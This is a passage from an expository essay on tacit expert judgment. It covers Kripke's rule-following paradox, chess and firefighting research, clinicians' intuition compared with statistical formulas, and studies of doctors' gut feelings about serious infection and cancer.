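Saul Kripke drew a much more drastic conclusion in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose that someone has only ever added numbers below 57 and now answers 125 to the question "68 + 57". A sceptic suggests that in the past this person used the plus sign for a different function, "quaddition":

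$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x < 57 \text{ and } y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If so, the answer that fits their past usage is 5. Kripke agreed that the suggestion is crazy, but every sum the person has ever done fits both functions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), the sceptic grants the person a perfect memory and full access to their own mind, and still asks which fact about them made addition the function they meant. If the person cites a general rule they learned for adding, the sceptic reinterprets its words.

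Appealing to how they were disposed to answer would not help either, because nobody is disposed to give any answer for numbers too large for a human brain to handle. Some people are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to "19 + 19", and that answer would be correct if dispositions fixed what people meant. Finally, a disposition determines only what a person would answer, but the question was what they should answer.

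The sceptic concludes that if no fact makes it true that someone means addition by "plus", then "the entire idea of meaning vanishes into thin air". Kripke called that conclusion insane and intolerable. He proposed, on Wittgenstein's behalf, that people may properly describe someone as meaning addition when that person's answers agree with the community's often enough. Critics reply that this proposal needs facts about what complies with the community's standard, which are the kind of facts the sceptic denied.

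Wittgenstein probably did not hold the sceptic's view. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* points out that Kripke offered the argument only as it had struck him. Johannessen, in *The Paradox in PU § 201*, reports that most Wittgenstein scholars attacked Kripke for forgetting the second part of the passage he relied on, where Wittgenstein traces the paradox to a misunderstanding. Johannessen reads Wittgenstein as rejecting the idea that understanding always requires an act of interpretation. Philosophers have not settled how to answer the sceptic, and Reiland's *Rule-Following II* surveys recent answers and newer puzzles.

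This dispute does not excuse experts from giving reasons they owe. If the sceptic were right, nothing would make it incorrect to read "refer any feverish child who looks seriously ill" as an instruction to send every such child home, and a thermometer reading would have no better support than a wild guess. The sceptic's argument applies equally to every judgment, so it gives a surgeon no special excuse. By contrast, the shared argument assumes that people do apply rules correctly and shows only that they cannot state everything that enables them to.

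### Complete reasons and adequate ones

Because of the regress, no person or machine can give complete reasons for a judgment. A given judgment may still have adequate reasons. The regress is also not evidence that experts deserve special deference, because it applies equally to the consultant, the new nurse and a clerk copying figures into a form.

Ryle held that it is always possible in principle to state the reasons for a skilled person's actions and explain why they tend to succeed. He also wrote that experts cannot tell us what they know and can only show it by performing well, which may seem to excuse them from giving reasons. These claims are compatible if he meant that hearing the reasons does not make the listener skilled. A reviewer, like the investigator of the bicycle accident, does not need to be skilled.

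Near the end of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein wrote that some people are expert judges of whether a show of feeling is genuine. He thought people learn this judgment through experience and the occasional tip. In his view, its rules form no system, and only experienced people can apply them correctly. Some of the evidence is "imponderable", such as a subtle glance or tone of voice. But he thought the experts' claims could be tested, because people with better knowledge of mankind generally make more accurate predictions. Imponderable evidence of a substance's chemical structure, he added, would have to prove itself through consequences that people can weigh. Similarly, a connoisseur may feel sure that a painting is genuine without being able to say why, and documents may later show whether that judgment was right.

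## Skilled intuition in chess, firefighting and nursing

Wittgenstein thought that expert judges show their worth by predicting better than other people. Psychologists have since studied such experts directly, starting with chess players, whose results show clearly who is good.

### What chess masters see

In research published in 1946, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot gave chess players of different strengths a position and asked them to think aloud while they chose a move. He found that masters looked about as far ahead as weaker players and considered about as many moves, perhaps fewer. But strong moves occurred to masters almost at once, while weaker players spent much of their time on the consequences of bad moves. De Groot judged that Max Euwe, a former world champion, understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

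De Groot also let players look at a position for about five seconds and then rebuild it from memory. Masters and grandmasters typically put 23 or 24 of the 25 pieces on the right squares. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated this test with a master, a good amateur and a beginner, and added boards on which they had scattered the pieces at random. On average, the players placed this many pieces correctly after one look:

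| Position | Master | Amateur | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real middle game (24–26 pieces) | about 16 | about 8 | about 4 |
| Real endgame (12–15 pieces) | about 8 | about 7 | about 4 |
| Random | fewer than 4 | fewer than 4 | fewer than 4 |

Their master did worse than de Groot's, and complained about positions taken from the middle of an exchange of pieces. On a new set of positions without such exchanges, the master got 81 per cent of the pieces right, the amateur 49 and the beginner 33. Three players are a very small sample, but these figures are close to de Groot's.

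The results from the random boards suggest that masters don't simply have better memories. People can hold only about five items in short-term memory, so a master who remembers twenty pieces must be grouping them into familiar clusters of four or five, which Chase and Simon called chunks. Players group pieces too fast to describe the process accurately, so the researchers filmed them rebuilding the boards. A player would put down several pieces in quick succession, pause for two seconds or more, and then put down several more. Chase and Simon treated each burst as one chunk, which let them learn something about what the master knew without asking for an explanation.

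Chase and Simon estimated that a chess master recognises 50,000 to 100,000 patterns on sight. Kahneman and Klein add that strong players need about a decade of serious play to build such a collection.

Later research has modified this theory without overturning it. Pooled results from many experiments show that strong players recall random positions slightly better than weaker players, probably because a few familiar patterns turn up by chance. In 1996, Fernand Gobet and Simon proposed that masters also organise chunks into templates, which can cover the whole board. A template has a fixed core, such as the pawn structure typical of an opening, and slots for details that vary from game to game. A computer simulation supported the figure of about 50,000 chunks. Players also recalled mirror images of real positions less well than the originals, which suggests that each chunk is tied to particular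 squares.

A chess master asked to explain a move can usually say what it threatens, and a weaker player can check the answer. Kahneman and Klein note that even moves only Fischer or Kasparov could find made sense to other grandmasters once someone explained the idea. But the threat does not explain why the master thought of that move out of the thirty or so legal ones. A full explanation would involve thousands of stored patterns. Anyone could draw one of them on a diagram, but nobody could list them all, and the master does not know which ones brought the move to mind.

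### Decisions at a fire

Chess players usually have time to think, but fire commanders often have less than a minute to decide. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 officers, with an average of 23 years' experience, about 32 difficult incidents. Most commanders considered only one option, although the researchers had expected them to weigh two instead of a full range.

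The researchers identified 156 points at which a commander could have acted differently. At 127 of these, the commander recognised a familiar type of situation and knew what to do about it. Commanders consciously compared options at 18 points and had to devise a new plan at 11. They rarely felt that they had made a decision, and interviewers sometimes had to suggest the alternatives.

Klein's team called the resulting account the recognition-primed decision model. It works like this:

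1. The commander recognises the situation as typical of its kind, which brings a plausible action to mind.
2. The commander imagines carrying out the action and looks for problems.
3. If there are none, the commander goes ahead. If there is a problem, the commander tries to adjust the plan.
4. If no easy adjustment works, the commander imagines the next most plausible action instead.

Commanders can often describe how they imagined a plan would go, because imagining it is deliberate, but recognition is automatic and much harder to describe. One officer led a crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the source of the fire. It did not have the expected effect, and the house was becoming intensely hot and very quiet. The officer did not know what was happening but ordered everyone out. Within a minute the floor collapsed, because the real fire was in the basement. The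 officer credited a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues inferred that the heat, the quiet and the water's failure to work as expected did not fit any pattern the officer knew.

Most reviewers would accept that explanation, but it is the researchers' inference, and it could justify the officer's decision without being what led to it. The officer did notice the heat and the quiet at the time, though, so the explanation is more believable than one based on clues found in the ruins.

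The interviews also made vague advice specific enough for trainees to use. Firefighting manuals required commanders to be able to tell when water was reaching the source of a fire. One commander described watching for white smoke, seeing none after about 30 seconds, and starting to suspect that the source was somewhere else.

The researchers studied how commanders decided but did not test whether they decided well. They also had no formal measure of whether two people would classify the same decision the same way. To avoid hearing only what they hoped to hear, they first pressed each commander for rules and comparisons, and explored other explanations only when the commander offered neither.

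Eight of the 18 comparisons came from one fire at an oil pumping station, which took about a week to contain and was unlike anything the local crews had faced. The crews made many of their decisions there in group discussions. They could probably have given fuller reasons for those decisions than for the ones they made at ordinary house fires, where they had far more skill.

### How the neonatal nurses knew

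Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter used the same style of interview in their 1993 study of the neonatal nurses described earlier. The infection was sepsis, which spreads through a baby's whole body. A blood culture can detect it, but according to an extract from Klein's *The Power of Intuition* on the bookselling site Biblio, the test takes 24 hours, by which time the baby may be beyond help.

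Klein's team had worked out the procedure with the fire commanders. The expert first tells the whole story without interruption. The interviewer then arranges the events on a timeline and goes back over them, asking what the expert could see at each point and what else they might have done. This is one of more than a hundred methods of cognitive task analysis.

The nurses had been using a range of cues and patterns. Zehnder, Law and Schmölzer report in *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* (2019) that 36 per cent of the cues behind correct early diagnoses were missing from the medical literature and from training materials. They included poor muscle tone, swelling and what the nurses called "sick eyes". According to Kahneman and Klein, a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so someone who knew only the adult signs could have misread them.

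Crandall and another colleague confirmed the findings with nurses at a different hospital and wrote a programme to teach the signs to newcomers. Textbooks later included the new cues. Militello then applied the method to the bowel disease mentioned earlier, which kills 20 to 40 per cent of the babies who get it. Its early signs can look like those of an immature digestive system. Many of them mean little unless they appear together, so a useful list has to include the combinations that matter.

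These studies suggest that experts can explain much of what they have not yet put into words. Careful questioning helped the nurses identify much of what they had relied on, though a newcomer who hears about "sick eyes" still has to see some to learn to recognize them. The interviews also started from cases in which the nurses were right, so they cannot show how often the same signs appear in healthy babies.

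Research on teaching gives a rough idea of how much experts leave out. Zehnder and colleagues report that medical experts typically fail to mention about 70 per cent of the critical decisions in a procedure when they describe it to novices. In one assessment, surgeons described 22 per cent more steps after cognitive task analysis, an interview method, than when they taught unprompted. The two figures count different things, but the interviews seem to recover much less than experts leave out. Even so, a meta-analysis found that instruction based on such interviews raised learning by 0.87 of a standard deviation, a large effect. The method is slow, and its results depend on choosing real experts.

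A list of cues can also be less useful to an expert than to a beginner. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe an experiment in which doctors diagnosed skin diseases from a photograph, a written list of every sign in it, or the list followed by the photograph. Trainees did better when they read the list first, but dermatologists and family doctors did worse. All the signs on the list were present, but only some mattered, and the experienced doctors already knew where to look.

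*Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* explains that some hospitals let nurses summon an emergency team on worry alone, without having to explain it, although in 2015 it was unclear whether this improved patient outcomes. A newer system called CONCERN calculates hourly risk scores from how often and when nurses check on each patient. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* credits it with faster treatment and better outcomes, following a randomised trial published in 2025. The score can alert a doctor that nurses are watching a patient closely, but the doctor still has to find out why.

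### When people misreport their reasons

The neonatal nurses admitted that they could not explain their judgments, but the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often give confident explanations that are wrong. The title of their paper, *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reverses Polanyi's best-known remark, that we can know more than we can tell.

In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the researchers asked whether it might have had an effect, nearly everyone denied it, often with a worried look.

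Nisbett and Wilson also discussed an older experiment by Norman Maier, who asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart for anyone to hold both. The solution was to set one swinging. Maier gave a hint by brushing against a cord as he passed, and people usually solved the problem within a minute. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint when he asked how they had done it. One participant, a psychology professor, described picturing monkeys swinging from trees.

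Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked about the causes of their behaviour usually name whatever cause seems plausible. Observers who only heard a description of the situation tended to give the same explanations as the participants. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, a person's account of their own reasons may be no better than an intelligent stranger's guess. The stocking study is weak evidence about experts, though, because the shoppers were comparing identical stockings.

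K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied to Nisbett and Wilson in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), arguing that people can accurately report what is in their short-term memory by thinking aloud during a task or describing their thoughts immediately afterwards. Reports become unreliable when people are asked about something they never attended to or about general causes, or when so much time has passed that they have to reconstruct the answer. This explains Nisbett and Wilson's examples while leaving many reports trustworthy. It also helps explain why experts can be worse than learners at describing a skill. With practice, steps that once required attention become automatic and no longer leave anything in short-term memory to report.

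De Groot's chess players met Ericsson and Simon's conditions. They could report which moves they were considering, though not what had brought those moves to mind. The fire commanders did not meet the conditions, because they were explaining incidents that were often months old, and 11 of the 32 had happened more than three years earlier. Klein and colleagues accepted that introspection gave them no direct access to the commanders' thinking, and used it as a source of hypotheses.

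For teaching, the cue an expert reports may be good enough, even if the expert was responding to something else. A hospital can check whether babies with "sick eyes" go on to develop sepsis, whatever the nurse who mentioned the eyes had actually noticed. But a court that wants to know why a nurse waited two hours before calling a doctor needs the nurse's actual reason, and testing the cue on other babies will not supply it.

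### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman and Klein started with opposite views of expert intuition. Klein had spent years with firefighters who impressed him, while Kahneman admired Paul Meehl's research showing that simple formulas usually predict better than clinicians. They agreed on Simon's definition of intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A nurse recognises a sick baby much as anyone recognises that a friend is tired.

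Two conditions follow from this. First, the environment must be regular enough to contain valid cues, or signs with a stable relationship to what happens next. A building probably gives some warning before it collapses, but public information suggesting that a share will rise should already have affected its price. Kahneman and Klein add that it must be possible in principle to specify valid cues, even if the expert cannot name them. If they are right, an investigator could in principle identify the cues behind any skilled intuition.

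The second condition is enough practice to learn the cues, with quick and clear feedback. Misleading feedback can be worse than none. An early twentieth-century doctor often had hunches about which patients would soon develop typhoid, and he examined their tongues by touch. His hunches kept coming true because he did not wash his hands between patients and was spreading the disease.

Confidence is a poor substitute for checking these conditions. As a young officer in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure that he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt certain. Larrick and Feiler report that people who are 90 per cent sure of a prediction are typically right about 70 per cent of the time. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often reflects how well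 the available information agrees, so several weak clues that repeat the same thing can make a person very sure.

A chess master meets both conditions. The rules never change, the whole position is visible, and opponents often punish a bad move within minutes. Masters also practise for thousands of hours. Their first impression of a position therefore deserves considerable trust even if they cannot explain it.

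Long-range political forecasters fail the first condition. Philip Tetlock followed experts' predictions over many years and found them no more accurate than those of ordinary newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein blame the task, because small accidents can change large events. They ask the reader to imagine the twentieth century if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The forecasters were highly educated and could no doubt explain their predictions at length, but that did not make the predictions accurate. Larrick and Feiler make a similar point about astrologers, who can reason consistently and even eloquently about the stars.

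Judges are harder to classify. In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau included them in a list of professions whose experienced members perform poorly. But Kahneman and Klein warn that professionals are often skilled at some parts of their work and not at others, and judges do several jobs. When they predict whether a defendant will reoffend, the feedback is slow and one-sided, since a judge who keeps someone in prison never learns whether that person would have reoffended if released. Judges who decide that a witness is lying seldom find out whether they were right.

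Rulings on points of law may be more predictable, because lawyers with similar training often agree on how a case should be decided. Judges also get some feedback on these rulings from appeals, but most losing parties never appeal. When one does, the judge waits months for the result and learns only whether more senior judges agree.

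## Clinical judgment and the challenge from evidence-based medicine

Doctors, like judges, often get poor feedback on their decisions. A patient who recovers might have done so without the treatment, and one who never comes back may be well or may have gone to another doctor. *Evidence-Based Medicine* (1992), a manifesto by a working group of doctors mostly from McMaster University in Canada, argued that intuition, unsystematic experience and reasoning about how diseases work are not sufficient grounds for clinical decisions, and that doctors should also examine the results of clinical research.

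### The 1992 manifesto and the 1996 definition

The group illustrated the change with a 43-year-old man who has just had his first seizure and fears another. In the old way of practising, a junior doctor repeats her senior colleague's view that the risk is high, and the man leaves vaguely alarmed. In the new way, she spends half an hour and $2.68 searching the literature and finds a sound study. She tells him that his risk of another seizure is 43 to 51 per cent within a year and 51 to 60 per cent within three years, but probably below 20 per cent once he has gone 18 months without one. Another doctor could look up the study and find fault with it, but it would be hard to do that with the senior colleague's impression.

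The group wanted teachers to tell trainees what each decision rested on, even when the basis was weak. In one sample explanation, a patient has a 4 per cent risk of a major vascular event in the year after a heart attack, and aspirin cuts that risk by a quarter. Treating 100 such patients therefore prevents one event, and since aspirin is cheap and fairly safe, the patient should have it. In another, a doctor recommends ten days of antibiotics for pneumonia but admits that the number is arbitrary, because nobody has studied the question systematically. A reviewer might find the second explanation more useful, since it shows that a colleague who chose eight days was not making a mistake.

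The manifesto described clinical experience and instincts as a crucial and necessary part of becoming a competent doctor, and warned against dismissing signs just because nobody had tested them. It also urged experienced clinicians to "dissect" how they reach a diagnosis and explain it to learners, which is close to what cognitive task analysis does. The group admitted that it had no trial showing that doctors who practised evidence-based medicine had healthier patients. It offered a rationale instead, and conceded that compelling rationales had often proved misleading.

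Opposition grew, and in 1996 David Sackett, one of the group's leaders, published an editorial with several colleagues that defined evidence-based medicine as "integrating individual clinical expertise with the best available external clinical evidence" (quoted in Kelly, 2018, *The need for a rationalist turn in evidence‐based medicine*). This became the standard definition. It made experience one of the two parts of evidence-based medicine, whereas in 1992 experience had been something doctors needed but should not rely on alone.

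This was more a change of emphasis than of doctrine. Kelly points out that the 1992 group wrote rules for evaluating research but none for clinical judgment, and did not acknowledge that applying its rules also takes judgment. The 1996 editorial did not make clear how doctors should combine evidence with expertise. It called for "explicit" use of evidence without saying how explicit doctors should be about their expertise, so it gave little guidance to a doctor whose experience conflicted with trial results.

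### When a formula beats the clinician

Psychologists had already given doctors grounds to distrust their intuition. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas. The outcomes ranged from success at college to reoffending. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, yet did as well or better in almost every study. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such comparisons and found that the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Clinicians were substantially more accurate in only 6 to 16 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis.

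Lewis Goldberg reported a stranger result in 1970. He asked 29 clinicians to judge from patients' scores on a personality test whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he then fitted an equation that predicted that clinician's judgments:

$$J = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_kx_k + e$$

Here *J* is the clinician's judgment, each *x* is a test score, each *b* is the weight the clinician seemed to give that score, and *e* is the part of the judgment the equation could not predict. Goldberg dropped *e* and used the rest of the equation to diagnose the patients. He had fitted the equations to the clinicians' judgments without using the correct diagnoses. Even so, the equations were usually slightly more accurate than the clinicians. The average correlation with the correct diagnosis was 0.28 for the clinicians and 0.31 for the equations.

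The part that Goldberg dropped contained any subtle patterns that a clinician noticed but the equation left out. It also contained the clinician's inconsistency, since a tired or distracted person may judge the same scores differently on different days. Dropping both usually improved accuracy, so for most of the clinicians the inconsistency must have done more harm than the subtle patterns did good.

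A crude explicit model of an expert's judgment can be more accurate than the judgment itself. Goldberg's equations did better than the clinicians they modelled without capturing everything the clinicians knew, so it is not enough to defend an expert by saying that no formula captures everything the expert knows. But such a model would be a poor answer to a court that asked why a clinician had called a particular patient psychotic, because an equation can predict a judgment without describing how anyone reached it. A model also needs inputs, and supplying them can itself take judgment. Goldberg's patients had filled in a questionnaire, but on a ward somebody has to decide whether a baby is drowsy.

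Meehl accepted that clinicians should sometimes overrule a formula. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, it makes sense to ignore the prediction after learning that he has just broken his leg. But a broken leg is an easy reason to state, so the example does not support overruling a formula without giving a reason.

Recent medical studies mostly support Meehl. Yang, Mullan and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive accuracy of surgeon gestalt for adverse postoperative outcomes*, reviewed 34 studies, covering 33,657 patients, of how well surgeons predict deaths and complications from their overall impression of a patient. Surgeons were good at telling high-risk patients from low-risk ones but usually overestimated the risk of death. In the largest study of mortality, with 5,099 patients, surgeons overpredicted deaths within 30 days by 64 per cent, and a scoring tool overpredicted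 them by 30 per cent. In all nine studies that compared predictions of death, at least one tool ranked patients by risk better than the surgeons did, although the investigators had usually chosen which tools to test. Tools that combined a score with the surgeon's impression did best, so surgeons were apparently noticing something that the scores left out.

*Machine-Learning Models Outperform Clinicians in Predicting Postnatal Growth Failure* (2026) gives a more discouraging example. Nine specialists in newborn care tried to predict which very small babies would grow poorly. They scored 0.51 on a scale where guessing would score 0.5, and they seldom agreed. Nurses scored 0.50, although nurses on such wards can recognise sepsis early.

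Formulas do not always predict better than clinicians. In *Prognostic predictions in psychosis* (2025), a machine-learning model and a group of psychiatrists were about equally accurate, and neither was very good. The psychiatrists changed about a quarter of their predictions after seeing the model's, but roughly as many got worse as got better.

### Whether applying evidence takes tacit skill

Polanyi's followers object instead that evidence is no use to a doctor who lacks the tacit skill to apply it. The physician Stephen Henry argued in *Recognizing Tacit Knowledge in Medical Epistemology* (2006) that evidence-based medicine rests on a mistaken belief that all real knowledge can be explicit. Its supporters write rules for evaluating research and applying it to patients. When critics show that these rules are not enough, the supporters add rules for interpreting them or fall back on vague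 concepts. Henry allowed that many doctors hold a milder version of the doctrine, but he feared that managers would take the strong version literally and suppress doctors' tacit knowledge as unreliable and biased.

Henry's criticism does not fit the manifesto very well. The 1992 group wrote that experienced colleagues have insights into questioning and examining patients that "can never be gained from formal scientific investigation". The criticism applies better to a manager who treats a guideline as complete. Michael Rawlins, who chaired NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for England, seems to have shared this worry. Kelly reports that Rawlins often told people that guidelines were not tramlines.

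Thornton, in *Tacit knowledge as the unifying factor in evidence based medicine* (2006), extends the argument to the research itself. He draws on Collins's study of scientists trying to copy a new kind of laser. None succeeded from written sources alone, and everyone who succeeded had been in contact with somebody who had already built one. One of them, Bob Harrison, ignored a difference in the thickness of some wires that Collins and a student thought might be important. Harrison was right to ignore it, but no circuit diagram could list every difference that does not matter.

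Running a clinical trial takes similar skill, and so does deciding whether its results apply to a particular patient. The manifesto acknowledged that most patients would not have qualified for the most relevant trial, because they were too old or too sick, or had other illnesses. Thornton adds that Wittgenstein's regress also applies to guidelines, but he still thinks guidelines are useful to people with the background skill.

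Doctors' need for tacit skill is a good argument for training them, but a weak one for accepting verdicts they cannot explain. A doctor who follows a guideline relies on tacit skill as much as one who departs from it, so the need for that skill favours neither. A doctor who thinks a trial does not apply to a patient can usually say why. For example, the trial may have excluded people over 75, and the patient is 90 and has failing kidneys. The doctor can state that reason even if a reviewer would need medical training to weigh it.

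Harrison's skill also had a public test, because his laser would either work or not. A doctor's unexplained judgment about one patient has no test as clear, but researchers can check whether such judgments tend to be right across thousands of patients.

### Gut feelings about sick children

General practitioners (GPs) often see feverish children before the characteristic signs of a serious infection have developed. *Experiences and service-uptake factors of receiving and providing care for meningitis* (2026) quotes a GP who said that doctors make many decisions "for reasons that you can't define".

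In *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children*, Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues (2012) tested doctors' gut feelings about 3,890 children who saw a GP or community paediatrician in Flanders with a recent illness. At the end of each consultation, before any test results arrived, the doctor recorded a clinical impression, meaning a judgment from the history and examination of whether the illness was serious. The doctor also recorded whether they had a gut feeling that something was wrong, even without knowing why.

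The doctors judged 3,369 of the children not to be seriously ill, but six of these later went into hospital with a serious infection. The doctors had had a gut feeling about two of the six, and about 44 of the other 3,363, who had no serious infection. Acting on the feeling could therefore have caught those two cases, but with 44 false alarms.

The figures also show how much a gut feeling should change a doctor's estimate. It occurred in 33 per cent of the children with a serious infection and 1.3 per cent of the others, so it was about 25.5 times as common among the seriously ill. This ratio is called the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the odds of illness before the feeling by the likelihood ratio gives the odds afterwards:

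$$\frac{6}{3363} \times 25.5 \approx 0.0455 \approx \frac{1}{22}$$

Odds of 1 to 22 are a probability of 1 in 23, or 4.3 per cent. Before the doctor considered any gut feeling, the probability was about 1 in 560. If the doctor had no such feeling, it fell to about 1 in 830.

Serious infection was thus far more likely when a doctor had the feeling, yet 22 out of 23 children who prompted it did not have one. Whether the feeling is reliable enough to act on depends on what the doctor does next. The researchers recommended a full examination, advice from a more experienced colleague, and clear instructions to the parents about what to watch for. A 4 per cent risk easily justifies those steps, but it would not justify a dangerous treatment. The estimate is very uncertain because it depends on two children. The true likelihood ratio could plausibly be from 8 to 82, which would mean a probability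 of between about 1 and 13 per cent.

The researchers could partly explain the feelings. Doctors were much more likely to have one if a child had had convulsions or lost weight, or if the parents said this illness differed from earlier ones. A high temperature made no clear difference. Together, the recorded features explained only about a third of the variation in the feelings, so the doctors were also responding to other things, or responding inconsistently.

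Experienced doctors had these feelings less often than junior doctors, and their feelings were no more accurate. Van den Bruel and colleagues suspected that doctors gradually come to include what triggers the feelings in their conscious assessment. This would be the opposite of the usual account, in which practice makes a skill automatic and harder to describe.

In *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions*, Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues (2018) studied 8,394 children with a cough and respiratory infection who saw GPs or nurses in England. More experienced clinicians had gut feelings more often. Clinicians also acted on these feelings, prescribing antibiotics to 82 per cent of the children they had a gut feeling about and 26 per cent of the others.

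Children who prompted a gut feeling were more than twice as likely to go into hospital within 30 days. But the link almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for other factors, especially wheezing and recession, in which the skin pulls in around the ribs as a child struggles to breathe. The clinicians had recorded both signs themselves. Turnbull and colleagues concluded that some clinicians may be using gut feeling as a stand-in for signs they could have named, and may overvalue it.

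Their study does not refute the Flemish one. The English clinicians reported gut feelings about a fifth of the children, so they probably often meant only that the child was ill. When the researchers looked only at children whom clinicians had rated as mildly ill, which is closer to the Flemish definition, the result was too imprecise to confirm or contradict the Flemish finding.

Urbane, Gaidule-Logina and colleagues (2019), in *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, studied 162 feverish children at a hospital emergency department in Riga, 46 of whom had a serious bacterial infection. A doctor's gut feeling that something was wrong had a likelihood ratio of 3.1 overall, 4.9 for qualified paediatricians and 2.4 for trainees. The researchers considered this of limited value. That seems a little harsh, since the feeling raised the probability of infection from 28 to 55 per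 cent. But in 21 of the 23 cases where the feeling was correct, the child also had at least one recognised warning sign, such as drowsiness or fast breathing. Feelings of reassurance were more informative. Doctors felt reassured about 46 of the 162 children, and only two of those had a serious infection.

| Study | Children | How often doctors had a gut feeling | Risk with the feeling | Risk without it |
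|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van den Bruel and colleagues | 3,369 whom doctors judged not seriously ill | 1.4% | 4.3% (serious infection) | 0.1% |
| Turnbull and colleagues | 8,377 with a cough and respiratory infection | 20% | 1.8% (hospital admission) | 0.7% |
| Urbane and colleagues | 162 with fever in an emergency department | 26% | 55% (serious bacterial infection) | 19% |

The feeling was associated with a higher risk in all three studies, but their results differ on whether it adds anything to signs that a doctor can name. It seems to have added little in Riga and England. The Flemish doctors' feelings added something to their clinical impressions, but more careful use of the recorded signs might have done the same.

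A doctor's overall judgment can still be a better guide to serious illness than any single sign. *Signs and symptoms of serious illness in adults with acute abdominal pain* (2024) found that the doctor's clinical diagnosis was the strongest indicator of serious illness, and that many classic textbook signs were nearly useless on their own. In *Parental Ability to Identify Severe Illnesses in Their Children* (2026), however, a question about one specific sign produced fewer false alarms than a question about parents' overall impression. Among parents whose child was not severely ill, about 73 per cent correctly answered no when asked whether they felt that something was seriously wrong, compared with 89 per cent when asked whether the child was paying them less attention than usual.

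Doctors may also have gut feelings for reasons unrelated to the child. Cuypers, Dessers and colleagues (2025), in *Physicians’ appraisal of parental concerns*, held focus groups with 30 Belgian doctors. One GP thought that trainees who learn from an anxious doctor come to have such feelings more readily. Another described being less alert after several nights of broken sleep. These explanations are the doctors' own and could be wrong. But a doctor who has no idea what prompted a gut feeling cannot rule out that lack of sleep influenced it.

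Trying to put the feeling into words can help. *A Reflective Verbalization Strategy to Trigger Alternative Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2025) describes a doctor who diagnosed a gut infection in a 30-year-old man with fever, vomiting and diarrhoea. The doctor felt that something was wrong but could not interpret the feeling, and sent the man home. The patient came back after losing consciousness and was found to have toxic shock syndrome. Doctors are more likely to remember a case like this, where the unease proved justified, than the times when it came to nothing.

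Doctors can also use a feeling without explaining it. Van den Bruel and Thompson describe a rule that treats a serious infection in a child as very unlikely if none of four features is present: a gut feeling on the doctor's part, breathlessness, a temperature above 39.5°C, and diarrhoea in a child aged 12 to 30 months. The rule flagged 97 per cent of children with serious infections and cleared 87 per cent of the others. Anyone can check how the doctor applied the rule, even if the doctor cannot explain the gut feeling.

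### Gut feelings about cancer

The evidence on cancer is more favourable to gut feelings. *Understanding the role of GPs' gut feelings in diagnosing cancer* (Friedemann Smith, Drew and colleagues, 2020) combined four European studies. The odds of a cancer diagnosis were 4.24 times as high when a GP had recorded a gut feeling, with a plausible range from 2.26 to 7.94. In one of the studies, from Norway, 58 of the 1,515 patients who prompted a gut feeling had cancer, compared with 24 of the other 3,854. The four results varied a good deal, mainly because of a Danish study of patients GPs had already referred for investigation. Without it, the pooled figure rose to 5.43 and the variation disappeared.

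Experience may matter more with cancer than it did with feverish children. In a Dutch study, when GPs with over 15 years' experience referred patients on a gut feeling, 43 per cent of those patients were diagnosed with cancer within three months. For less experienced GPs, the figure was 26 per cent.

These results probably overstate the value of gut feelings somewhat. The pooled figure comes from simple counts, which cannot separate a gut feeling from the weight loss or other symptoms that may have prompted it. The Norwegian GPs also investigated about 90 per cent of the patients they had a gut feeling about and 31 per cent of the rest, so they were more likely to find cancer in the first group. In *Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value* (2022), which covered 1,487 patients in Spain, GPs had felt a sense of alarm about only 59 per cent of those who received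 a cancer diagnosis within two months.

GPs do not always tell specialists about these feelings. England's guideline on suspected cancer advises GPs to trust their intuition but, as Friedemann Smith and colleagues note, doesn't explain how to apply this advice. Some GPs recalled specialists rejecting referrals for lack of clinical evidence when the patient did have cancer. Others left gut feelings out of their referral letters, or ordered tests that needed no specialist's approval. A report by NHS England and two cancer charities suggested that GPs could use risk calculators to help "legitimise" urgent referrals that began with a gut feeling. A letter based on the calculator's score would give the specialist a reason that justifies the referral but leave out the gut feeling that prompted it.

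In Denmark, GPs may give a gut feeling as an explicit reason for sending a patient with vague symptoms for cancer tests. It was the second most common reason they gave. Because they wrote it down, researchers could check it against the results. About 24 per cent of the patients whose GP had recorded a gut feeling had cancer, compared with 14 per cent of the other patients referred in the same way.

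## Judges' hunches and what their written reasons record

Judges have to give legal reasons for most of their important decisions, and they often publish those reasons. A Danish GP may write "gut feeling" on a referral form, but a judge who gave that as the ground for a ruling could expect an appeal. Many judges still admit that they rely on trained intuition, so their work is a good test of whether skilled people's written reasons match how they reached their decisions.

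### The hunch and the apologia

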